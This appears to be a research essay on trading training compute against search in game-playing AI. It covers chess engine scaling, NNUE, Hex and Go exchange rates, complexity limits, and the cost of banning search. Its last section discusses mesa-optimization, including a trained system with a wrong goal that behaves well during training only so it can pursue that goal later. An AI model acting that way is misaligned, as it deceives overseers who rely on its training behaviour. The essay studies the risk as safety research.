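Regan calculates in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that, with m legal moves in every position and a depth of d plies, minimax examines about m^d positions and alpha-beta at its best examines about m^(d/2). For 36 moves and 8 plies, alpha-beta examines 1.7 million positions instead of minimax's 2.8 trillion. The best case requires the engine to try the strongest moves first, so engines search to depth 1, then depth 2 and so on, and use each round to order the moves for the next.

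These cutoffs still leave about six moves per ply. Modern engines reduce this further by skipping moves that look bad or searching them less deeply. At depth 50, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per ply. These extra shortcuts rely on guesses, and according to Stockfish's developers, the shortcuts make the engine miss some short checkmates until it searches much deeper.

Since 2020, the values have come from an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. It takes basic inputs such as the locations of the pieces and returns a value for the position, but no move probabilities. Because a move changes few of the inputs, the engine recalculates only part of the network. *Useful data*, a page of test results from the Stockfish project, reports that removing these partial updates slowed a 2023 version from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million. One evaluation takes less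 than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Graphics cards are of little use because they work best on large batches, and alpha-beta needs most values before it can select the next position to search.

### From Thompson's experiments to 70 Elo per doubling

Ken Thompson made the first well-known measurements around 1980 with the chess machine Belle. He had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, the extra ply was worth 241 Elo in the first match and 168 in the second. With so few games, each figure has a standard error of up to 100 Elo, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. A larger experiment matched every depth from four to nine plies against every other, and the gain from each extra ply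 shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2,000.

The forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* quotes Thompson's 1982 estimate that each doubling of computing power was worth 100 Elo. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, it takes about 2.5 doublings, so his figure agrees with a common estimate at the time of 250 Elo per ply.

In the same thread, Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, estimates that an extra ply adds only about 50 Elo. The value of a doubling fell by much less than the value of a ply, because an extra ply in a modern, selective engine often takes less than twice the time. Depth is a poor unit for comparing engines from different periods, so later tests mostly vary thinking time or nodes.

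One such series, discussed in *Doubling of time control*, used the engine Komodo in 2016. The shortest games gave each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and each later setting doubled both:

| Seconds per game | Elo gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 20 | 144 |
| 40 | 133 |
| 80 | 112 |
| 160 | 101 |
| 320 | 93 |
| 640 | 73 |
| 1,280 | 59 |
| 2,560 | 51 |

A forum member fitted a levelling curve to these results. It predicts 33 Elo for the next doubling, then 20, 11 and 7.

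The usual rule of thumb is 70 Elo per doubling. Kai Laskos gave that figure in *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth* and predicted that it would fall to 50 by 2017. Komodo's last doubling came close to the prediction, but its first was worth almost three times as much, so a figure is of little use without the thinking time. In Stockfish's own tests, the gain also depended on thinking time. In 60-second games, one version given eight times as long as its opponent won 561, lost 5 and drew 434, a gain of 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. In 10-second games, the same advantage was worth about 390 Elo, or 130 per doubling.

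Adding processors helps slightly less than adding time. In the 60-second games, running the search on eight threads gained 179 Elo, compared with 218 from more time, because parallel searches use their nodes less efficiently.

### Halving Stockfish 8's time, twelve times over

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, follows one engine over a much wider range of search. It starts from a public rating of 3,302 for Stockfish 8 on an old Athlon processor with 15 minutes for 40 moves, or about 17.5 million nodes per move. A modern machine can search that many nodes in 2.24 seconds, so the engine played with that much time per move against a copy with half as much. That copy then played another with half its time, and so on, down to 4,300 nodes per move. Matches had 100 games in the first half of the series and 1,000 in the second.

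The individual steps are uneven (one halving cost 53 Elo and the next 175), so averages over four steps are more informative. The last column gives the same averages for Houdini 3, an engine that someone else had tested in 2013:

| Nodes per move | Stockfish 8's Elo | Gain per doubling | Houdini 3's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 | 226 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 | 135 |
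| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 | – |

The two engines gained equally from doubling short searches, but between one and four million nodes Houdini still gained 86 Elo per doubling, while Stockfish gained 32. When asked about the rule of 70, the post's author called it forum wisdom and "perhaps not the last word". The rule was roughly right for Stockfish 8 at a few hundred thousand nodes per move but failed at about a million, which the test machine reached in a seventh of a second.

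The first halving lowered the engine's rating by 14 Elo, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in 100 games. The total loss of 97 Elo over the top four halvings is better evidence. An engine that loses so little from a sixteenfold cut can still play well on very old hardware. The post estimates that Stockfish 8 running on a 1997 home computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, about nine years before the programs of the time did so on home computers.

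### Stockfish 13 from 1,000 nodes to 200,000

The best calibration for shorter searches comes from *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, which Braun used to rate a self-play network. In it, Meloni limited Stockfish 13 to a fixed number of nodes per move. To tie the ratings to a human scale, Meloni used Fruit 2.2.1, an older engine rated 2,830 on a Swedish list that included games against people, and cut its thinking time to match the list's hardware. Where Fruit was too strong or too weak to be a useful opponent, Stockfish played itself at different node limits. Meloni ran more than 110,000 games in total.

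Braun read eight ratings off the resulting curve. Dividing each gain by the number of doublings (going from 2,000 to 5,000 nodes is 1.32 doublings) gives:

| Nodes per move | Elo | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,700 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,890 | 190 |
| 5,000 | 2,220 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 2,470 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 2,700 | 230 |
| 50,000 | 2,960 | 197 |
| 100,000 | 3,100 | 140 |
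| 200,000 | 3,230 | 130 |

The gain per doubling rises at first and then falls, as in the S-curves that Epoch AI fitted to Hex, although the initial rise is small given that the figures were read off a graph. A tenfold increase from 1,000 nodes adds 770 Elo, and the next adds 630. Braun's network never gained more than about 500 Elo from a tenfold increase.

Stockfish needs these steep gains because it uses so little knowledge to evaluate each node. The Leela network that Meloni rated plays about as well with a single evaluation as Stockfish 13 does with 5,000 nodes, and with 100 nodes it plays about as well as Stockfish does with roughly 60,000.

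Stockfish searches even 200,000 nodes in a fraction of a second, so the whole table covers searches much shorter than normal. Meloni continued to 256 million nodes per move and found that the curve became almost flat.

### Draws hide part of the gain

Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, writes that top engines gain "almost 0 elo points" from doubled speed. This is nearly true for long games from ordinary openings, where strong engines draw nearly every game against each other. As early as 2020, Stockfish 12 had lost only 13 of 1,390 blitz games on one rating list.

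An Elo lead is calculated from the average score, and draws pull that score towards 50%. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, which is a lead of only 60 Elo. Without the draws, the lead would be 391 Elo. When 98% of games are drawn, even a player that wins all the others scores 51% and leads by 7 Elo.

Test organisers reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. The engines play each position twice, swapping colours. A stronger engine can then win with the better side and draw with the worse one, so fewer pairs end level.

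The Stockfish project's tests of version 17 against version 14 allow a direct comparison. Version 17 always had 10 or 60 seconds per game (plus a small increment), while version 14 had the same time, four times as much or eight times as much. From the change in score, each doubling gave version 14:

| Version 17's time | Openings | Elo per doubling, up to 4 times the time | Elo from 4 to 8 times |
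|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Balanced | 49 | 26 |
| 10 seconds | Unbalanced | 62 | 59 |
| 60 seconds | Balanced | 26 | 12 |
| 60 seconds | Unbalanced | 38 | 42 |

The last doubling is worth about half as much as the earlier ones in balanced openings, but unbalanced openings show no clear decline within either time setting. At 60 seconds and eight times the time, 92% of the game pairs from balanced openings ended level, compared with 49% from unbalanced ones. Draws do not fully explain the diminishing returns, because the gain in unbalanced openings is also smaller in the longer games.

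Newer engines don't necessarily gain less from speed either. When versions from Stockfish 5 to 17.1 each played a copy of themselves with a 20% difference in time, the side with more time led by 28 to 39 Elo, with no steady trend, and roughly half the games were draws. Matches against a copy probably exaggerate the gain, as Alsakka found. For instance, turning off NNUE's partial updates lowered the rating by 68 Elo in 60-second games from unbalanced openings. That is 76 Elo per doubling of speed, twice what version 14 gained against version 17.

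How much more time an older engine needs to match a newer one is a better measure, since it doesn't depend on how much draws compress the scale. Version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to match it in the 10-second tests, and about 16 times as long in the 60-second tests. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tests stopped at 8 times. The newer version replaces more search in longer games because each doubling of search time adds less strength there.

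In the Komodo thread, Laskos later withdrew his general claims about the value of a doubling, saying that it depends on the openings, the opponents and how the rating program treats draws. He also warned that a perfect engine could end up with a lower Elo than an imperfect one. The starting position is almost certainly drawn, so a perfect engine might play any drawing move, while an imperfect engine that sets traps could win more games against weaker opponents.

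### What NNUE was worth in doublings

Before NNUE, Stockfish valued positions with a formula that experts had written by hand and tuned through test games. In August 2020, the project compared the two methods at equal time and published the results in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*:

| Time per game | Threads | NNUE's lead in Elo | Wins per loss | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 93 | 2.8 | 45% |
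| 20 seconds | 8 | 89 | 4.8 | 61% |

The Elo lead hardly changed with the longer search, but the ratio of wins to losses rose by 70%. NNUE's advantage may well have grown without raising its Elo lead, because more games were drawn.

A lead of 93 Elo is equivalent to 0.7 doublings of search, or 1.6 times as much search, if each doubling adds 130 Elo, as in Stockfish's earlier 10-second tests. If each doubling adds 70 Elo, as the rule of 70 assumes, the lead is equivalent to 1.3 doublings, or 2.5 times as much search.

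The figure is much larger for long searches. Meloni also tested Stockfish 13 with NNUE switched off, and found that at very high node counts the old formula needed 16 times as many nodes, or four doublings, to match NNUE. The formula was about twice as fast to calculate, so in time the factor was 8, or three doublings. This advantage was worth only about 100 Elo at equal nodes and 50 to 60 at equal time. Below about 800 nodes per move, the old formula was as good as the network and sometimes better, so NNUE replaced no search there.

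The gap later widened. In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers reports a gain of about 130 Elo for the first version released with NNUE, which also included new tuning of the rest of the engine. The Stockfish wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old formula about 250 Elo behind NNUE. The project removed the formula in August 2023.

NNUE has also made engines benefit less from a large endgame database, where they can look up perfect play for positions with up to six pieces. In 10-second games, access to the database added 16 Elo to Stockfish 11, the last version without NNUE, but only 7 to Stockfish 12 and 3 to Stockfish 15. A test of 50,000 games with Stockfish 17.1 showed no benefit.

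### Better knowledge is not the same as more training

These three or four doublings don't give an exchange rate between training compute and search. That rate compares the same kind of network at two levels of training. The old formula wasn't a network, and its knowledge came from people, so there is no earlier amount of training compute to divide by.

The compute behind the newer networks is also hard to count. The first NNUE networks learned from the engine's own searches of millions of positions. The network in Stockfish 18 learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and for Stockfish 19 the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions. A full count would have to include those evaluations and some share of Leela's training, which consisted largely of search.

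Stockfish's design changed along with its training data. Stockfish 18 gave the network new inputs that show which pieces are under threat, refined the search, and gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns, removed the smaller of its two networks, and gained up to 44 more, according to Stockfish's developers. Neither figure separates the effect of more training from the effect of a better design.

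To measure how much training compute replaces search in Stockfish, someone would have to train one NNUE design with several amounts of compute and test each network at several node limits. The networks would have to be about the same size, because a larger one takes longer to evaluate each node.

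## Why the measured rates differ

Stockfish has no measured exchange rate because nobody has varied its training separately from its design. The rates for other programs range from about 0.2 in one chess project to 1.6 among weak Hex players. Part of this spread reflects real differences between games and players, and the rest comes from differences in what the studies varied and what they counted.

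### The cases side by side

Jones measured the figures in the first Hex row of this table, and Epoch AI measured those in the second. The Connect Four and Pentago figures are from Neumann and Gros. Braun trained the small chess network that learned from self-play, and Alsakka trained the one that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

| Game and players | Elo per tenfold training | Elo per tenfold search | Exchange rate | Search tested | What counts as training |
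|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 board | 500 | S-curve, no single slope | 1.2 in FLOP | 1–512 nodes | Training run, in FLOP |
| Hex, second fit | S-curve | S-curve | 1.6 (weak players) to 0.7 (strong), in FLOP | From 1 node | Training run, with one rule for network growth |
| Connect Four | 220 | Not measured | Not measured | 300 simulations in the main tests | Self-play evaluations only |
| Pentago | 220 | Not measured | Not measured | 300 simulations | Self-play evaluations only |
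| Go, KataGo | 680 late in training | 500–830 | 0.8–1.4 in nodes, 0.3–0.9 in FLOP | Several hundred visits | GPU-days |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | Not measured without search | About 500 | Not measured | 1 to roughly 10,000–20,000 | – |
| Chess, small self-play network | About 90 (0–650) | About 400 | 0.2 (0–1.6) in nodes | 1–100,000 | Hours of the whole run |
| Chess, small network taught by Stockfish | About 100 | 180 | 0.5 (0–1.2) in either unit | 1–12,800 | Positions, without Stockfish's own work |
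| Chess transformers | 185 | 218–266, from other networks | 0.7–0.85 in evaluations, negative in FLOP | 1–400 | Network training, without Stockfish's own work |
| Chess, Stockfish | Not measured | 770, falling to about 80 | Not measured | 1,000 to 17.5 million nodes | – |

In every game, a tenfold increase in training or search adds a roughly constant number of Elo points over the middle of the range, and the gains shrink at the top. That rate is an average, though. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that AlphaGo Zero's training also went through jumps followed by plateaus.

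A small amount of search improves play a lot. The first hundred searches added 600 to 800 Elo to Braun's network, depending on the opponent. But the first few nodes may add little, because a search has to be deep enough to include the opponent's reply.

### Distance from perfect play

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that two systems whose compute grows exponentially eventually converge to the same score on any measure with an upper limit, even if one system's compute grows much faster. Elo has such a limit at perfect play, so close to that limit extra training adds almost nothing.

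Jones trained Hex players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and found that perfect play took 7 times as much training compute with each step up in board size. While a player was still improving with compute, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo on every board. If a training budget is just enough for perfect play on the 7×7 board, the 9×9 board, two sizes larger, needs 49 times as much. That is about 1.7 tenfold increases, so the same budget leaves a 9×9 player about 850 Elo below perfect play. Multiplying the budget by ten would then add about 500 Elo on the 9×9 board but nothing on the 7×7 board, where play is already perfect.

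This explains the falling rate among strong Hex players, but not the low rates in chess. Braun's network was rated about 2,375 with 64 searches per move when training had almost stopped improving it, and more search could still add nearly 900 Elo.

### What the extra training compute pays for

A bigger difference between Hex and chess is whether the network could grow. In Jones's data, each training run follows an S-curve and ends on a plateau. The slope of 500 Elo is measured along the frontier, the line through the best player at each level of compute, which moves to larger networks as compute increases. Neumann and Gros found that players keep improving well past the point where a larger network would have been a better use of the compute. A developer who trains one network until it levels off is therefore using compute on the least productive part of its curve.

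In an invented example, ten times the search adds 400 Elo, while ten times the training adds 500 Elo on the frontier but only 100 to a network that is nearly finished. The exchange rate is then 1.25 on the frontier and 0.25 for the nearly finished network. Braun's late measurements are of a nearly finished network, which is probably the main reason for the rate of 0.2. Braun tried a larger network, but only as a short continuation of the same run.

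When the network grows, the rate also depends on whether search is measured in nodes or in compute, because a larger network uses more compute per node. Jones and Epoch AI both give the Hex rate in compute per move, and KataGo's rate is similar to Jones's only when KataGo's is measured in nodes. If the networks on Jones's frontier grew as fast as the best ones in Connect Four, where size rises as compute to the power 0.62, the Hex rate in nodes would be about 1.8. In either unit, training probably replaced more search in Hex than in Go.

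Extra training compute can go into more data, more parameters or more passes over the same data, and these improve play by different amounts. In Alsakka's fully connected networks, the first three doublings of the data added 280 Elo per tenfold step, while making the network 3.3 times larger added 52 Elo, or 100 per tenfold step. Both changes raise training compute in the same proportion. Dividing these gains by Alsakka's 180 Elo per tenfold step of search gives a rate of about 1.6 for data and 0.6 for size. These rates are only an illustration, because the search figure comes from a different network. The last doubling of the data added only about 100 Elo per tenfold step, so by then data had no advantage over size.

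Training more times on the same data can take little extra compute and add little strength. In 90-minute tests, Braun's program was about equally strong whether it trained on each position four times or eight. Going from four to eight doubles the number of network updates but leaves the number of self-play games unchanged, so whether training has increased depends on which is counted.

Another way to spend training compute is to search more before each move in self-play. Jones used 64 nodes, Neumann and Gros 300 simulations, and Braun between 300 and 600 during the run. Going from 64 nodes to 640 takes ten times as much self-play compute for the same number of games. If this raised the finished player by 150 Elo, while ten times as many games raised it by 500, the rate would be about 0.4 for the longer searches and 1.25 for the extra games, with search at decision time again worth 400 Elo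 per tenfold increase. Nobody has measured the real figures. Neumann and Gros list the amount of search among the settings most likely to change their exponents, and Braun lists longer self-play searches among the next things to test.

The quality of the search varies too. Jones used a modified form of MCTS that needed far fewer nodes, with an exploration constant of 1/16 where earlier programs used about 2. If 64 nodes of such a search match 256 of an ordinary one, every equal-strength curve moves by a factor of four but keeps its slope, so the exchange rate stays the same. The range changes, however, because Jones's 512 nodes would correspond to about 2,000 ordinary ones, where further search may already be adding less. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a different modification, which changes the search in chess self-play to alter the share of drawn and decisive games, and so changes the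 training data even if the number of nodes stays the same.

### Traps that a single evaluation misses

In some positions one good move depends on a long forced sequence, and a player that does not calculate it loses a piece or the game. Alsakka tested how far ahead a chess program must look before search helps, using alpha-beta search to a fixed depth with a neural network judging the final positions:

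| Depth in plies | Elo gained over the raw network |
|---|---|
| 1 | −34 |
| 2 | 103 |
| 3 | 110 |
| 4 | 238 |
| 6 | 447 |

Looking one ply ahead did not help, and may have hurt, because the program captured defended pieces without seeing the recapture. The rating was no higher at seven plies than at six. Alsakka's explanation is that a fixed-depth search gives every line the same effort and amplifies errors in the network's values, while MCTS averages those errors out.

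The amount of search a better network saves depends on how many moves it leaves in doubt. If a network leaves six plausible moves at each ply of a six-ply forced line, the search has 6^6, or about 47,000, lines to check. If better training cuts this to two moves per ply, only 64 lines remain, so training has reduced the search by a factor of more than 700. But if the better network wrongly rules out the key move, the search may need many more nodes than before to find it.

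The rate for a whole game therefore depends on how often such traps occur and how well the network's training covered them. In Connect Four, positions that need a long calculation are often openings that appeared thousands of times in training. No study has sorted positions by the depth of their traps and measured a rate for each group, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Rating scales that stretch or compress

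Researchers often choose a measure because it ranks AI models correctly, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that such a measure can still misstate the size of the gaps between models. A correct ranking is enough to calculate an exchange rate between training compute and search if the method directly matches players of equal strength.

Dividing the two slopes can give a misleading rate if they were measured at different strengths or against different opponents. Suppose training and search each add 200 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, but measured differences above 2,500 are only half their true size. If the training test uses players below that level and the search test uses players above it, the measured slopes are 200 and 100, which gives a rate of 2 instead of the true 1. Draws compress the top of the chess scale in this way, whereas Go has no draws, as *Search-contempt* notes.

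Several of the studies show how much a rating scale can vary. Jones normally rated Hex players by matching all of them against one another, which gave a slope of 500 Elo per tenfold increase in training. Rating them only against one top player gave a slope of 600. Alsakka's tests of fixed-depth search were meant to compare searches on one network, but the rating of the player without search ranged from 1,661 to 2,187. Stronger opponents in the later tests may have caused most of this variation.

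The measured rates also depend on how players choose moves in rating games. Neumann and Gros added a little randomness, set by a temperature parameter, because two players would otherwise repeat the same game. Too much randomness lets weak players score more often and shrinks the Elo gaps. In later work on Connect Four, they changed only the temperature and got a different slope for network size. The slope changed even at low temperatures, where players still chose good moves as often as before, because the games passed through different positions.

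These errors are too small to explain the whole table. Jones's two methods differ by a fifth, while the central estimates for chess and Hex differ by a factor of two to eight. Network growth and the choice of what to count as training can produce differences that large by themselves.

### Can a network of fixed depth replace a deeper search?

All these causes affect how much training compute is needed to replace search, but it is unclear whether training can replace search completely. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) asks whether search at run time is a fundamentally new capability or one that more training could supply. It notes that finding the best strategy in a board game can take a great deal of computation, even though checking who has won is trivial.

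We can make this doubt precise with complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The theory covers Hex, Go and chess on n×n boards, where n can be any number. Deciding which player can force a win from a given Hex position is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, however long the calculation takes. Go is at least as hard. Chess with no limit on the length of the game is harder still, and provably takes exponential time.

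One evaluation by a network is a much more limited computation, because a network with 40 layers performs only 40 steps in sequence, however wide the layers are. On an n×n board, an evaluation takes polynomial time if the depth is fixed and the width is polynomial in n. If such networks always found a winning move when there was one, anyone could find the winner from any Hex position in polynomial time by letting the network play both sides, since a game lasts at most n² moves. But deciding the winner is PSPACE-complete, and nearly all complexity theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for such problems, although nobody has proved it.

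Unlimited training would probably not get around this. Even if developers trained a separate network for every board size, with any amount of compute, what each one learned would still have to fit into a polynomial number of weights. Theorists believe this is impossible too, but again have no proof.

The argument applies equally to ordinary search and to the raw network. A search with 1,600 nodes, or any number polynomial in n, also takes polynomial time, so it cannot play perfectly on every board either. The only searches the argument doesn't apply to are those that grow exponentially with n.

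A modest search adds sequential steps, because each simulation can depend on the results of earlier ones. With the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, 1,600 simulations can run about 61,000 main layers in sequence, compared with 38 for the network without search. Following a ladder across a Go board may need such a long sequence. Making the network ten times wider adds no sequential steps. Theorists also believe, though they have not proved it, that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial time cannot be solved by any fixed-depth network of polynomial size.

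This might partly explain why training added more Elo in Hex, where the networks grew deeper as well as wider, than in Connect Four. But Jones's deepest networks had only eight layers, and no one has tested depth separately from width.

The argument from complexity theory proves nothing about real boards, because their size is fixed. A 9×9 Hex board has at most 3^81 arrangements of pieces, about 4 × 10^38, so a large enough table could list the best move in each. In practice, networks can be far smaller than such a table. Jones reached perfect play on this board with about 500,000 parameters in two main layers of 512 neurons, plus a 64-node search. Complexity theory also concerns the hardest positions, whereas an Elo rating depends on the positions that players reach.

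Jones's experiments give some idea of how the training compute needed for perfect play grows with board size. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells and multiplies the number of arrangements by about 130 million, but the training compute rose only sevenfold. Search stayed at 64 nodes on every board, so the extra difficulty was handled by training alone. The growth was still exponential. If this continued, a 19×19 board would take 7^10, or about 280 million, times as much training as a 9×9 board. Training could therefore replace search completely in a game of practical size in principle, but it could require far more compute than is available.

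### The experiment nobody has run

Separating these causes requires training players with several amounts of compute and testing each at several amounts of search, using enough network sizes to find the best one for every combination of training and search. Jones and Epoch AI came close to this in Hex. Nobody has published such an experiment for Go or chess.

A chess version could use four training budgets, each ten times the last, and five network sizes that vary both depth and width. Most of Braun's comparisons used a single training run, so chance could explain the results. To reduce that risk, each combination of budget and size needs about three runs, for a total of about 60. Every run should complete its own learning-rate schedule, because KataGo's late jump shows that a network saved mid-run can look weaker than its training compute would allow.

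Testing the 60 networks with 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 nodes per move gives 420 players. Their ratings give the equal-strength curves directly, without dividing slopes from separate tests. The best network size should be chosen twice for each combination, once at equal nodes and once at equal FLOP per move, because Neumann and Gros found that the best size depends on the budget for a move. All the players should meet in one pool with outside engines and start from unbalanced openings to limit draws.

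The cost is modest by the standards of AI research. If the largest budget is ten times the $43.20 that Braun's run cost, the four budgets together come to

15 × ($432 + $43.20 + $4.32 + $0.43) ≈ $7,200

The rating games would add little compute. At 1,000 games per player and 52 moves per game, the 420 players would need about 17 billion simulations, a sixth of Braun's estimate for one training run. Larger networks would increase the compute needed. Repeating part of the grid with 100 and 800 searches per move in self-play would also show how much the search used in training matters.

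The results at one node per move would be the most informative. If the raw networks keep gaining Elo as training compute increases, the grid would show how much training it takes to match a 64-node or 256-node search, at least up to ten times Braun's compute. If they level off while the same networks with search keep improving, that would be direct evidence of a limit to how much search training can replace. Comparing deep and wide networks would then show whether the number of sequential steps sets that limit.

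## What forbidding search would cost

No experiment has tested a ban on decision-time search, so estimates of the extra training compute it would require have to rely on the rates measured so far. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times the training compute. For AlphaGo Zero, slopes borrowed from other games give estimates from 18,000 to 5 billion times. Near perfect play, even unlimited training might not replace search. A ban would also stop only part of the search, because networks learn from the results of searches and can learn to look ahead internally.

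### Why anyone would forbid it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a trained system might come to search for ways to reach a goal that nobody intended. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimizer because it searches for network weights that score well. The trained network may contain only fixed rules of thumb, or it may run a search of its own, which would make it what the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

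Developers choose the score that training improves, but not the objective of any search the network learns. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and both earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that looks for red things would still plan skilfully, but it would pursue the wrong target. In the most extreme case, a system with the wrong goal behaves well during training only because that serves its goal later. A ban on search is attractive because a system that can't search couldn't make such plans either.

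Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a network that searches. Suppose a task has N different situations, each of which needs its own strategy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can itself apply x bits to whatever situation it meets, and spreads the rest over all N situations. Each situation then receives

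(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and training directly supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits. With 40 situations, the best x is 20, and training directly supplies only 15 of the 35 bits. When a task is more varied, it is better to leave more of the work until the network faces a particular situation.

Search can easily replace training even though it uses far less compute. Jones gives the same reason for this result, which was at first surprising. Search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

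### Built-in search and learned search

The arguments in the 2019 paper only partly support a ban on search, and the paper does not propose one. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, because training would then work out more rules in advance. They also conjecture that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.

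But they call such a penalty "a double-edged sword". If a network learns to search anyway, a shortage of time favours objectives that are easy to calculate. Their example is a child who avoids stubbing a toe. Evolution selects for reproduction, but working out how a sore toe affects reproduction twenty years later would take a lot of thought, and disliking pain takes almost none. A network short of time is similarly more likely to pursue a simple stand-in for the intended goal, and in new circumstances pursuing the stand-in may not achieve that goal.

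Hubinger and colleagues also argued that the stronger the search programmers build in, such as AlphaGo's tree search, the less a network gains from learning another one. Removing the built-in search could therefore make a network more likely to learn an internal search, whose objective developers can neither set nor easily inspect. They thought that a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

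Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, connected this debate to playing strength by asking how good a fully trained AlphaZero would be with its tree search turned off. The answer would help show how powerful an AI system can be without search. AlphaGo Zero's ratings answer the question for Go, where turning off the search lowered its rating by 2,130 Elo.

### The price in Hex

Jones found that ten times the training replaces about fifteen times the search. Turned round, a tenfold cut in search takes 0.85 of a tenfold step of training, so replacing a search of n nodes with a single evaluation multiplies the training compute by n^0.85:

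| Nodes per move | Training needed to replace them |
|---|---|
| 16 | 11 times |
| 64 | 34 times |
| 512 | 200 times |
| 1,600 | 530 times |

(Jones tested searches of up to 512 nodes, so the last row is an extrapolation.)

This calculation assumes that the network stays the same size. If Jones's networks grew as fast as the best ones in Connect Four, the rate in nodes would be about 1.8, and replacing 512 nodes would take only 32 times the training. The single evaluation would then need about nine times as much arithmetic as one by the old network. A rule against search would have to specify whether it limits evaluations or arithmetic, because a developer could meet a limit of one evaluation by using a much larger network.

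The training compute needed to replace search also depends on how strong the player is. At Epoch AI's rate for weak players, replacing 512 nodes takes about 50 times as much training compute. The rate for strong players gives 8,700 times as much, but only if it holds over all 512 nodes. In Epoch AI's fit, trading search for training at that strength is useful only over a 13-fold range of search.

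### Three prices for Go

For Go, the size of the gap is known but not how fast more training would close it. If each tenfold increase in training adds a fixed number of Elo points to the raw network, the training needed is

multiplier = 10^(gap / Elo per tenfold step)

Nobody has measured this slope for AlphaGo Zero's raw network, and three borrowed slopes give very different prices for the 2,130 Elo. The last column shows how long AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run would take on the same machines if the developers multiplied its compute by that amount:

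| Borrowed slope | Where it comes from | Training multiplier | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Elo per tenfold step | Hex, fitted slope | 18,000 | 2,000 years |
| 120 Elo per doubling | Hex, rule of thumb | 220,000 | 24,000 years |
| 220 Elo per tenfold step | Connect Four and Pentago | 5 billion | 500 million years |

The first two slopes come from the same experiment. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two thirds of the games, a lead of 120 Elo. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. But the fitted slope of 500 Elo per tenfold step equals 150 Elo per doubling, or a score of 70%. Rounding 70% down to two thirds makes the training compute needed to make up for the lack of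 search 12 times higher.

The estimates differ this much because the slope is in the exponent. A slope less than half as steep more than doubles the number of tenfold increases in training compute needed, from 4.3 to 9.7. The gap is also in the exponent, so errors in it have a similarly large effect. If self-play ratings exaggerate AlphaGo Zero's gap by a quarter, the true gap is about 1,700 Elo. The first estimate then falls from 18,000 times the training compute to 2,600 times, and the last falls from 5 billion times to 56 million times.

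Two other estimates are lower. At KataGo's late slope of 680 Elo per tenfold step, closing the gap takes about 1,400 times the training compute. Applying Jones's exchange rate directly to the search gives 2,500 to 4,500 times, if the full program searched 10,000 to 20,000 positions per move. The KataGo slope at least comes from Go, the game in question, though from players that searched. All these figures assume that a rate holds for at least three tenfold steps beyond anything measured.

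### When the extra training pays for itself

A player without search can be cheaper overall if it plays enough moves to make up for its extra training. Let T be the training compute of the player that searches, n its nodes per move and f the arithmetic for each evaluation. Its rival without search needs k times the training. Over m moves, and with networks of equal size, they cost

with search: T + m × n × f

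without search: k × T + m × f

The two are equal when

m = (k − 1) × T / ((n − 1) × f)

For large k and n, this is roughly (k / n) × (T / f), where T / f is the number of evaluations that would use as much compute as the original training. At the Hex rate, k / n is n^−0.15, so a larger search slightly lowers the break-even point. At a rate of 0.5, which Alsakka's chess tests suggest, k is n², so the break-even point rises in proportion to the size of the search.

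Jones's networks for the 9×9 board needed as little as 500,000 FLOP per evaluation, and the largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP. Suppose a player with 5 × 10^14 FLOP of training searches 512 nodes per move. Its rival without search needs 200 times the training, which is the full 10^17. The rival becomes cheaper after

10^17 / (511 × 500,000) ≈ 390 million moves

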